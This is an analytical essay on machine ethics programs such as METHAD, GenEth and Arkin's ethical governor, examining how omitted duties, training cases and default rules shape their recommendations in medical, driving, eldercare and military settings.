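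The user of METHAD enters 20 parameters, including how much longer the patient might live with the treatment, how likely that gain is, how the treatment would affect the patient's quality of life, and how capable the patient is of making the decision. The program feeds these values into a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network whose nodes stand for concepts that people can name, such as "autonomy". Each node adds up the values that reach it through weighted connections and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation repeats until the values settle. The output runs from 0, strongly against the intervention, to 1, strongly in favour.

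The weights come from a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose results come closest to the given answers. It then combines these into new sets and occasionally changes a weight at random. Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections. Where a book did not suggest a solution, ethicists at their institute decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely recommend. The team trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this with three different splits of the data.

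When outputs of 0.5 or more were counted as approval, METHAD's answers matched those of the textbooks and ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Agreement on the test cases varied widely by type of case. It was 92% for patients refusing treatment, 60% for requests for, or provision of, futile treatment, and 27% for mental health, a category with only three cases.

METHAD at first had difficulty with competent patients who refuse a highly beneficial treatment, the situation in MedEthEx's first training case. The standard textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. METHAD's scores in favour of treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Many training cases had paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a strong recommendation to treat, and the algorithm apparently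 failed to learn that autonomy can sometimes override this. The team reduced the error by adding case variations in which autonomy was decisive. A duty included in the program can therefore have too little influence if it decides too few of the training cases.

METHAD had no node for justice. Beauchamp and Childress's principle of justice requires a fair distribution of healthcare resources, but Meier and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what is fair. Libertarians emphasise free choice, communitarians the welfare of the group, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Health systems differ along the same lines. The British National Health Service gives a large role to quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length of life with its quality, while American healthcare has traditionally left more to individuals. Countries also published quite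 different guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. To score justice, the team would have had to choose between these views, so they confined the program to the individual patient and left questions such as cost to the user.

These are good reasons not to pick a theory of justice in a pilot study, but they don't make the program neutral. Suppose one patient would gain two good years from a treatment, and another would gain five from the same bed. A utilitarian would give the bed to the second patient, an egalitarian might hold a lottery, and some would give it to whoever arrived first. METHAD, which has no information about the second patient, would recommend treating the first. In practice this gives fairness to others a weight of zero and leaves the user to correct a number such as 0.8 without knowing how large a correction fairness requires.

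Meier and colleagues add that distributive justice has little relevance in most discussions of individual cases. This is plausible for cases about a teenager's consent or how to interpret an advance directive, but less plausible for cases about futile treatment, where cost and other patients' needs are common reasons for stopping.

The omission could also distort the weights that METHAD gives to other considerations, just as leaving out fidelity distorted the reminder robot's. Meier and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call omitted-variable bias. In their example, a program with no input for losses in quality of life learns to recommend treatment whenever the patient would live long enough and consents, even if the result is excruciating pain. Similarly, if some committees rejected an expensive treatment partly for reasons of justice, because other patients needed the money,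 the training data would record the rejection without the reason. The algorithm might then give small gains in life expectancy too little weight, and give the wrong advice in a hospital with money to spare. Neither the 75% agreement nor the poor results on futile treatment show whether this happened. There were only nine futility cases, and many other things could explain the errors.

*The American Journal of Bioethics* published several commentaries alongside the paper. One group of bioethicists objected to its treatment of justice, arguing that developers cannot avoid the issue when designing or testing such a system because competing claims of justice affect which decision is right. They also wanted these programs to support human decision-makers without replacing them. Meier and colleagues largely agreed on this last point, as they had ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future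 and called for ways to override or appeal against a recommendation.

Other commentators questioned the framework and the standard of success. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compared METHAD with an alternative approach, the ADC model. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) contrasted clinical ethics with diagnostic imaging, where a good decision is one that diagnoses cancer if and only if the patient has it. It set two goals for decisions in clinical ethics, and accuracy is only one of them. METHAD's percentages measure agreement with textbooks and ethicists rather than accuracy itself. Where the ethicists had also set justice aside, a program that omits it could still agree with them perfectly.

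Designers could easily add a justice node, since a fuzzy cognitive map can take new nodes and connections. The program would also need information about people other than the patient, such as who else is waiting for the bed and how much they would benefit. Its training cases would have to include some in which fairness decides the outcome, with answers from people who share a view of what is fair. A hospital could train its own version on its country's rules, and Meier and colleagues mention adapting METHAD to regional and legal differences. The result would be complete only by the standards of those rules, so a utilitarian hospital's program would still omit what an egalitarian thinks patients are owed.

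### One duty instead of a list

Another response is to use a single principle instead of a list. The Andersons' group had already written a single-principle program, JEREMY, before it built MedEthEx. Named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, JEREMY follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. For each person and each action, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to +2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products for each action.

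JEREMY can account for the danger to the contagious man's daughter. Suppose that accepting his refusal makes an unpleasant illness somewhat likely for him (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5), while trying again is very likely to annoy him (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8). If he were the only person affected, JEREMY would recommend accepting. But accepting also makes it somewhat likely that his daughter will fall dangerously ill (−2 × 0.5 = −1), and trying again makes this unlikely (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4). The totals are then −1.5 for accepting and −1.2 for trying again, so JEREMY would recommend trying again. No one had to anticipate contagion for this to work, because the user only had to enter everyone the decision affects.

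Anderson and colleagues abandoned act utilitarianism because it can permit the violation of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, think that machines should eventually return to something like it. They argue that human beings have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that artificial agents have the same duties. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, even if it is not the best. They call their imagined machine HedonMed and concede that the technology for it was not yet available.

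Lucas and Comstock give an example similar to the scarce drug. Paul could take a medicine to relieve a small and tolerable pain, but Peter, who is nearby, will die without it. A doctor who weighs everyone's welfare equally will give it to Peter. A program that advised Paul's doctor using MedEthEx's three scores would not take Peter into account.

MedEthEx never challenges a fully autonomous refusal, and Lucas and Comstock expect the same of EthEl, but HedonMed would treat autonomy as one of many goods that contribute to a patient's welfare. Feeling in control of one's life is important to living well, so HedonMed would usually respect a patient's wishes, but on rare occasions it would override them for the sake of welfare. Anyone who thinks that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when this makes his life worse will say that HedonMed leaves out a duty. Lucas and Comstock reply that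 no informed and reasonable person would accept a compromise of their autonomy that was not in their best interests overall. This gives people a reason to reject harmful interference, but it doesn't show that they must accept interference that does them good, which is what the religious patient objects to.

Their account of EthEl wrongly makes the two machines look more alike than they are. They describe EthEl as adding up its scores and issuing a reminder once enough harm and benefit are at stake. In their example, not reminding the patient scores +2 on autonomy and reminding her scores −1. Under the principle MedEthEx learned, this difference of 3 would rule out a reminder while those scores stood, however dangerous the delay became. EthEl can remind a patient only if it treats her failure to take the drug as less than fully autonomous.

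Lucas and Comstock are also unclear about what counts as good enough. They call a decision adequate if it makes some people happier overall "without costing anyone unhappiness". By this standard, giving the medicine to Peter seems inadequate, because it leaves Paul in avoidable pain. At the end of the paper, they describe the machine's only duty as producing the greatest good. That would settle Paul's case, but it is a duty to maximise rather than to do enough good, and a programmer would have to choose between the two.

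Even a precise duty to promote welfare would leave out part of what people mean by justice. Suppose two patients would gain equally from the last bed, and the hospital has already passed one of them over twice. Total welfare is the same whichever patient gets the bed, unless being passed over again would cause extra distress, but many people would think the hospital owes it to the patient it passed over. Lucas and Comstock say that ethical decisions must be fair and just, and that no informed, reasonable person could reject the right ones. If that requirement rules out choices that welfare alone would allow, it is a second principle, and the designers must program it too. If it doesn't, HedonMed leaves out a consideration, just as MedEthEx leaves out justice.

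HedonMed would also use a list of rules when it lacked the time or information to finish its calculations. These would be rules of thumb of the kind that the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended for everyday life. Lucas and Comstock give the example of a dying patient whose family disagree about morphine. The patient cannot work out which choice would be better overall, and so relies on rules such as taking the medicine that the doctor prescribes. HedonMed would treat such rules as temporary and resume its calculations when it could. Until then, its advice would depend on which rules its designers had included. If none of them concerned other patients, it could make the same mistakes as MedEthEx about a contagious illness or a scarce drug.

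## GenEth: finding a missing duty through contradictory cases

If a doctor gave MedEthEx the right answers for both the contagious man and a man whose refusal endangers only himself, the answers would contradict each other, which would at least show that something was wrong. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that builds its list of duties from such contradictions. A longer account appeared in *Paladyn* in 2018.

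GenEth helps ethicists work out a decision principle for one type of dilemma at a time. The designers of MedEthEx chose its three duties before training it, whereas GenEth starts with no duties.

### From cases to duties

The user describes a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases. For each case, the user marks the preferable action, names the ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, and specifies the degree to which each is present or absent. The program infers a duty from each feature. For example, if the rejected action involves harm, the program proposes a duty to minimise harm, which the user can confirm or correct.

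Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, go through a session about a machine that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient doesn't take a dose, the machine can notify an overseer or not. They entered four cases:

| What is at stake | Approved action | What the case added |
|---|---|---|
| The patient will come to harm without the dose | Notify | A duty to minimise harm |
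| The dose would make the patient slightly more comfortable | Do not notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
| The dose would make debilitating symptoms vanish | Notify | A wider scale for benefit |
| The dose would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient does not respond at all | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

A single case revealed the need for a duty to respect autonomy. In the case of slight comfort, the preferable action lacked benefit, so GenEth proposed a duty to *minimise* benefit. The user rejected this, which left a duty to maximise benefit, under which the preferable action was the worse one. GenEth does not accept such a case as it stands, because an action can be preferable only if it does better than the alternative on at least one duty. It prompted for another feature, and the user named respect for the patient's autonomy.

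The other two additions came from contradictions between cases. A case involving slight comfort and one involving the end of debilitating symptoms both scored +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy if the machine notified the overseer, but their approved answers were opposite. A program can detect such a contradiction by comparing scores, then prompt the user to change one of the answers, name a feature that only one of the cases has, or score an existing feature on a wider scale. Here the user widened the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2. The resulting principle gave answers equivalent to those of MedEthEx's principle, although nobody had specified which duties GenEth should use.

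The case of the silent patient produced another contradiction because its scores again matched those of the case of slight comfort. This time the user named a missing feature, interaction with the patient. The differentials for notifying became (0, 2, −2, 2) for harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, respectively, and the last number distinguishes the silent patient from the one who refuses.

A contradiction doesn't show which way of resolving it is right. The user could have said that a patient who gives no answer has made no decision for the machine to respect. Notifying the overseer would then score the same on autonomy as not notifying, and the contradiction would disappear without a new duty. The choice could affect later cases, since a general duty to maximise interaction would count in favour of talking to a patient who wants to be left in peace.

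Some differences between cases shouldn't lead to a new duty. For example, an ethicist might approve notifying the overseer about a likely harm but not about an unlikely one. Anderson and Anderson class probability and time as "meta-features", which affect the scores for duties but which an agent has no duty to maximise or minimise. The user should then correct the score for harm instead of adding a duty.

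### The form of the principle

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx did. Its principle consists of one or more clauses, and one action is preferable to another if at least one clause holds:

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*₁ₘ) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*ₙ₁ and … and Δ*d*ₘ ≥ *v*ₙₘ)

Here Δ*d*₁ is the differential for the first of *m* duties, *n* is the number of clauses, and each *v* is a lower bound. A bound equal to the smallest possible differential excludes nothing, so the written principle leaves it out.

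The program begins with a single clause in which every bound is as low as possible, and raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative example. If this leaves a positive example uncovered, the program adds another clause and repeats the process. Anderson and Anderson call the resulting principle complete, but it is complete only for the training cases.

Every condition is a lower bound, so doing better on a duty can never make an action less preferable. This fits Ross's view that a duty always counts the same way better than it fits Dancy's view. A user who agreed with Dancy about the stolen book would have to name another feature, such as who owns the book, before GenEth could learn that the borrower need not return it to the lender.

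### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take control from its driver, who may be speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The car has five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each differential in the table is the score for taking control minus the score for leaving the driver in control.

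| Case | Approved action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, and the vehicle close behind will run into the car if it brakes suddenly | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
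| 5. The driver is going far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. A person is in the road, and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

If the designers had left out the duty to prevent imminent harm (the last column), Cases 1 and 6 would have the same differentials, (0, 0, −2, 0). The approved answer is to leave the driver in control in one case and to take control in the other, so no set of lower bounds could fit both. Anderson and Anderson do not consider this omission, but the result follows from their scores.

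The two cases match only in their differentials. In Case 1, both actions score +1 for preventing a collision and −1 for staying in lane, because the car avoids the object by changing lanes whoever is in control. In Case 6, both actions score zero on these duties. A check that compared the original scores would miss the match, but the learning procedure would still fail because it works with differentials. Case 6 would also indicate a problem by itself, because without the harm duty, taking control is worse for the driver's autonomy and no better in any other way.

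The same calculation for the other duties shows how much the six cases could reveal:

| Duty left out | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Case 2 contradicts Case 1 |
| Respect autonomy | In Case 1, nothing favours the approved answer |
| Keep to the speed limit | Case 5 contradicts Case 1 |
| Prevent imminent harm | Case 6 contradicts Case 1 |
| Prevent collisions | No contradiction |

Only Case 4 has a collision differential, and there the danger to the driver is already a reason to take control. GenEth could therefore use just the other four duties to learn a principle that gave the approved answer in all six cases. Now suppose a driver is about to reverse slowly into an empty parked car. Nobody will be hurt, and neither speed nor lanes are relevant. Without a duty to prevent collisions, the differentials are the same as in Case 1, so the system would let the driver hit the parked car.

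Even when a contradiction appears, the user has to interpret it. The designers could respond to Case 6 by counting a person as something the car can collide with, instead of adding a duty about harm. This would separate Case 6 from Case 1. But if hitting a person then scored the same as hitting a bale of hay, the list of duties would still be incomplete, and it would take another case to show this.

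### A listed duty without a weight

Adding the right duty may change nothing at first. After Case 1, GenEth's principle had a single condition, that the autonomy differential be at least −1. After Case 2, it made an action preferable if the lane differential was at least 1, or if the lane and autonomy differentials were both at least −1. Case 3 brought in the duties about speed and harm, but the principle stayed the same, because it already gave the approved answer. After Case 4, an action was preferable if any of these conditions held:

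- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3

Anderson and Anderson don't test this intermediate principle on the later cases, but their figures make it possible to do so. In Case 6, taking control has differentials of 0 for lane, 0 for collision and −2 for autonomy, so it meets none of the conditions. Leaving the driver in control reverses the signs, giving 0 for lane, +2 for autonomy and −2 for harm, which satisfies the last condition. The principle would therefore leave the driver in control with a person in the road, even though preventing harm had been on the list since Case 3.

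The four cases had not required the program to treat harm as a reason for taking control. In Case 3, harm was a reason to leave the driver alone, but autonomy alone justified that. In Case 4, the small difference in collisions was enough to justify taking control. The speed limit was also on the list, and the same principle would leave the driver in control in Case 5 too.

After all six cases, an action is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

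- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Taking control in Case 6 now satisfies the condition on harm, while leaving the driver in control does not satisfy any condition. When the system takes control for this reason, it can cite the condition and the case that supports it.

Anderson and Anderson admit that so few cases cannot cover everything one would expect of such a car. Even with the collision duty restored, the principle does not settle the case of the driver reversing into the parked car. Under the principle, taking control is preferable because the collision differential is above 1, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because the last set of conditions sets no limit on collisions. No training case had required the car to choose between respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing a collision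 that hurts nobody. Anderson and Anderson intend such principles to rank a machine's actions from best to worst, which is impossible when each of two actions is preferable to the other.

### How cases multiply

If actions score −1, 0 or +1 on each duty, a differential can take five values, from −2 to 2. Three duties then give 5³ = 125 possible profiles of differentials, and five duties give 5⁵ = 3,125. Swapping the two actions reverses all the signs, so an ethicist who settles one profile also settles its reverse, but five duties still leave more than 1,500 pairs of profiles. The six driving cases needed wider scales for collisions, speed and harm, with differentials from −4 to 4, which raises the number of profiles to 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225.

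The learned principle has to cover all the profiles that nobody has judged. With differentials from −2 to 2, the final driving principle always makes at least one of the two actions preferable. But in 2,327 of the 3,125 profiles, including the one in which every differential is zero, it makes each action preferable to the other (Anderson and Anderson do not give this count). Many of these combinations may never occur on a road, and further cases would tighten the conditions. But more cases would be needed as duties are added, since each new duty multiplies the number of profiles by at least five.

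GenEth gives users some help with this by prompting them for cases that involve duties, or combinations of duties, that the principle does not yet reflect. In the medication session, it detected that benefit played no part in the principle, which led the user to enter the case of debilitating symptoms. It also prompts for cases with the same features as an earlier one but the opposite answer. This second prompt is the right one for finding a missing duty, but it is much harder to answer, because users can construct a case about a listed duty from the list, while a case that depends on an unlisted duty has to come from their own experience or imagination.

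### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles by comparing the program's answers with those of ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its answers to questions. A machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists', but Anderson and Anderson did not specify how many.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. Five ethicists, including the project's own, took the test. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with the program's.

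The project's ethicist agreed with the program on every question. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls slightly, to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The most disputed subject was the refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the team had built MedEthEx.

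These results are better evidence about the verdicts in familiar cases than about the lists of duties. Only two of the driving questions were new: one about a driver who brakes for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle behind, and one about a driver who is mildly over the speed limit. If mild speeding scores one point each way, as speeding to the hospital does in Case 3, the final principle would have the car take control. This part of the principle came from a case in which the driver was far over the limit, and no training case set a lower limit on the speeding that justifies taking control.

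A test of this kind could help find a missing duty, because an ethicist who reads a description of a situation may notice something the scores leave out. Anderson and Anderson, however, suggested that rewording the questions to point more clearly to the relevant features could improve the results. This would remove disagreements due to misunderstanding, but also direct the ethicists' attention to the duties already on the list. Asking the ethicists for their reasons as well would be more likely to reveal a missing duty.

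### An eldercare robot with seven duties

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, use such a principle to choose everything that an eldercare robot does. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes both a virtual and a physical version. The robot has seven duties:

- honour commitments;
- maintain its own readiness;
- minimise harm to the patient;
- maximise good to the patient;
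- minimise non-interaction;
- maximise respect for autonomy;
- maximise the prevention of immobility.

The list includes readiness because Anderson and Anderson think even basic operating choices have ethical significance. For example, a machine that stays fully active uses more energy and wears out sooner.

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient about medication, engage with the patient, warn a patient who refuses, notify an overseer or look for a task. It bases the scores for these actions on ten things it can perceive, such as a low battery, a refusal of medication or a long period without movement. The principle then determines which action is best. In one set of sample scores, the duties concerning harm, non-interaction and immobility are zero for every action, and the others are as follows:

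| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good to the patient | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The best action here is to remind the patient, so the commitment to give the reminder outweighs both concern for the battery and the good the robot might do by looking for another task.

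For a robot that lives with someone, this list is a clear improvement on MedEthEx's three duties. It includes a counterpart to Ross's duty of fidelity, which the invented reminder robot in the first section lacked. But none of the ten perceptions would record that this robot had promised a patient not to involve her son. If she refused her medication, the commitment score for notifying him would not reflect the promise, even though the duty is on the list.

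Privacy is not one of the seven duties, although Anderson and Anderson had raised it when discussing the pillbox video. The nearest duty is respect for autonomy, on which notifying an overseer scores −2. If each differential took only five values, seven duties would give 78,125 profiles, and adding privacy would make it 390,625.

### Cases that nobody enters

GenEth can compare only the cases that somebody has entered, and every case in the medication session concerned a single patient. Suppose the overseer is the nurse from the previous section, who looks after 30 people. To reveal that a duty concerning other patients is missing, the ethicists would have to enter the same small problem twice, once on a quiet night and once when another patient urgently needs her. If they approved notifying her only on the quiet night, GenEth would report a contradiction, and they could add the duty. If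 nobody thinks of the busy night, the principle can fit every entered case and still lack this duty.

Entering more cases doesn't help if all the ethicists overlook the same duty. Anderson and Anderson mention slavery as an issue on which there is now a moral consensus but once was not. A panel of thinkers who accept slavery, training a machine to assign work, might enter hundreds of cases about enslaved people and agree about all of them. GenEth would find no contradiction, because the panel would consistently ignore what is wrong with these cases. Anderson and Anderson want machine ethics to allow for updates as people settle disputed questions, but in this example someone would first have to disagree with the panel.

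An ethicist can also make the opposite mistake of adding a duty that nobody really has. The ethicist may give different answers in two similar cases because of something irrelevant, such as the order in which they came up. GenEth lets the ethicist change one of the answers, but the ethicist may prefer to defend both by naming a feature that distinguishes the cases. This removes the contradiction by adding a duty based on that feature.

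### Relying on ethicists' intuitions

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to building a machine's ethics on moral intuitions. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found intuitions to be sensitive to morally irrelevant details. They quote a passage from Anderson and Anderson (2011), *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, that defends relying on ethicists, arguing that thinking long and deeply about ethical matters produces expertise. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. They acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence for this is indirect, because the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs.

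They also criticise the way the Andersons' programs represent autonomy. Their example is a company that could please the media and raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. They argue that if this benefits 10,000 people by one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent the false testimony, whereas −2 is enough if only one shareholder benefits. They see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

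This argument assumes that the program adds up its scores, and neither MedEthEx nor GenEth does. A condition such as "autonomy ≥ 3", which MedEthEx learned, decides the case however much benefit the other action offers. GenEth could learn a similar condition from cases in which ethicists reject the false testimony, without a score of −10,001. The example also involves lying and punishing an innocent person, so a system in which only autonomy counted against the false testimony would lack the duties most people would mention first.

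Hooker and Kim's objection to the medication case is harder to answer. They deny that notifying an overseer violates the patient's autonomy, because in their view an action violates autonomy only if it interferes with something the person plans to do. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but this is a preference about someone else's knowledge, not a plan of action. Autonomy would be at stake if the overseer reacted by withdrawing privileges the patient meant to use, but even then the patient might have consented to such a rule on entering the institution.

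If they are right about autonomy, GenEth's list may be missing a duty. In the case of slight comfort, benefit favours notifying the overseer, and autonomy would no longer count against it. Nothing on the list would then support the approved answer, so GenEth would prompt for another feature. Privacy is the obvious candidate. The ethicists may have had the patient's privacy in mind and recorded it as autonomy, which makes no difference to the training cases but could matter in others. For example, letting a relative watch the patient by camera would not interfere with her plans, so the action's autonomy score might not change, but it would clearly affect her privacy.

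Hooker and Kim would replace the list of duties with three tests, which they derive from the idea that reasons must be valid for everyone to whom they apply:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that its reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to an appointment fails this test, because if all drivers did so, the city would put a stop to it.
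- Joint autonomy: the action does not interfere with other people's coherent plans of action.
- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that the action produces at least as much good as any alternative that passes the other two tests.

Programmers would still have to judge the relevant facts and identify the real reasons for an action, but Hooker and Kim say they would not need moral intuitions. Doing without intuitions avoids the danger of copying ethicists' prejudices into a machine, but it also gives up GenEth's way of finding omissions, which depends on comparing the principle with independent judgements about cases. Someone who thinks it wrong to share a patient's secret, even when sharing it does some good and interferes with none of the patient's plans, will suspect that the three tests leave out a duty. If intuitions about cases do not count as evidence, it is unclear how that suspicion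 could lead to a correction.

### When ethicists disagree

GenEth also depends on agreement about the cases that ethicists do consider. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, maintain that machines should make only those decisions on which ethicists have reached a consensus. They don't expect this to exclude many useful machines, because they think people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat each other.

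When ethicists disagree, GenEth can at least help them find out why. They may see different features in a case, score the same features differently or give the duties different weights. Only disagreement about which features are present suggests that someone's list of duties may be incomplete.

How much a machine may decide depends on what counts as a consensus. Anderson and Anderson treated majority agreement on all 28 questions in their test as evidence of consensus. If consensus required all five ethicists to agree, a machine could act on only 17 of the 28. That stricter standard would make GenEth much less useful, but a majority vote could hide a missing duty by overruling a single ethicist whose different answer may be the first sign of it.

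In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen et al., 2019), Anderson and Anderson recommend keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. They also say their method does not permit inconsistency, so users must resolve every contradiction while the program is learning. Their co-author Erica Neely doubts that all contradictions can be resolved, since every ethical theory has limits, and she points out that we trust other people without expecting perfect consistency from them. Another co-author, Fabio Fossa, notes that a machine that froze whenever a situation called for moral evaluation would not be autonomous, and that a self-driving car may have to act faster than any human could intervene.

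Hooker and Kim object, much as Tolmeijer and colleagues do, that not making a choice is itself a choice. If ethicists disagreed about whether the car in the driving dilemma should take over, a car that declined to decide would leave the driver in control, which is the same result as siding with those who think it should not take over.

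## Arkin's ethical governor: what happens where the rules are silent

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an ethical control system for armed robots that also defaults to doing nothing. The robots hold their fire unless a rule requires them to shoot. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working system for explicit ethical reasoning in machines.

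### The test before a shot

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the ethical governor, the part of an autonomous system that checks every proposed use of lethal force. It is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out.

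It uses two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are the military's instructions about when to use force on a given mission. Obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. The robot fires only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies.
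4. Some combination of weapon, aim and firing position keeps the harm to civilians and their property proportionate to the target's military importance.

With prohibitions *f* and obligations *o*, the second and third conditions together are:

not (*f*₁ or … or *f*ₘ), and (*o*₁ or … or *o*ₙ)

If no rule applies, the first half of this formula is true but the second half is false, so the robot holds its fire and continues its mission. Arkin told Robohub in an interview that deontic logic, the logic of duty, covers prohibitions, obligations and permissions, but the governor has no separate permissions. Its obligations also serve as permissions, so no attack is allowed without also being required.

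Arkin's group tested the governor only in simulation. They assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately, but admitted that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations. In one test, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it may attack. The control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The governor blocks the attack because the laws of war protect cultural property and the cemetery is marked as a cultural landmark in the governor's data. It then reports the reason to the human commander.

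### Two defaults

The harm that a missing rule does depends on the default:

| Default | Missing rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: whatever is not forbidden is permitted | A prohibition | No rule protects cemeteries | The drone bombs a cemetery |
| Restrictive: whatever is not authorised is forbidden | A permission | The rules authorise attacks on convoys but not on a single lorry | The drone holds its fire while a lorry launches rockets at a village |

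Swapping the defaults would make both omissions harmless. A drone that needs authorisation would not bomb the cemetery unless a rule authorised it, and a drone that may do anything not forbidden could stop the lorry.

The governor's restrictive default makes up for a missing prohibition only when no obligation applies. Suppose its designers had forgotten the rule about cultural property. If the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack only convoys, it still doesn't attack the funeral. If they oblige it to attack any group of enemy soldiers in the area, it attacks unless the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate. One obligation in the group's simulations was simply to engage enemy convoys. With an obligation this broad, the prohibitions and the proportionality check have to rule out every convoy that the drone should spare.

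The governor checks only the use of lethal force and permits every other action by default. It also treats doing nothing as always acceptable, which is doubtful when a lorry is firing at a village. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate how inaction can matter morally with the distinction between active and passive euthanasia, which would make no sense if only actions needed justifying.

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for healthcare, reversing the relation between rules and actions. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that watches conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, which can make a person's face hard to read. When it detects cues such as raised voices, its rules select a spoken comment or a gesture. If no rule covers a problem, the robot doesn't intervene. For example, if the designers wrote a rule for raised voices but none for a caregiver who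 quietly ignores the patient, the robot will do nothing when the patient is ignored.

### A complete list of laws

The governor can only enforce the rules it has been given. Arkin's 2009 book, as quoted in Briggs's lecture slides *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2010), defines ethical lethal behaviour as behaviour that satisfies a set of constraints. These constraints have to span the laws of war and the rules of engagement "over the space of all possible discernible situations". The definition therefore requires the set of constraints to be complete, and the designers have to establish that it is before the governor can guarantee anything.

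Even a list that met this standard would be complete only as a statement of the law. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not represent compassion directly, and that some people may consider this a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. They reply that the laws of war already contain much of what compassion requires, such as protection for civilians and the wounded, so a robot that strictly obeys them does show compassion.

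This resembles Ross's treatment of lying, which he left off his list because he thought other duties covered it. The reply works for a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, but not for a healthy soldier asleep in a tent whom friendly troops could easily capture. The laws of war generally allow an attack on him, and the governor does too if an obligation applies and no civilians are nearby. Anyone who thinks the robot should spare him will say that the list lacks a duty, even if it represents the law accurately.

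### Guilt that only rises

The ethical adaptor, another part of Arkin's system, restricts the robot after something has gone wrong. It keeps a number called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that the number only changes the robot's behavior.

After each shot, the robot estimates how many civilians and friendly troops it killed or injured and how much civilian property it damaged. It compares these figures with the governor's forecast, and if the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set amount, guilt increases by

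*a*(*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is a weighted sum of the harm plus a term for criticism from human operators, and *θ* is a threshold set before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for missions of greater military importance.

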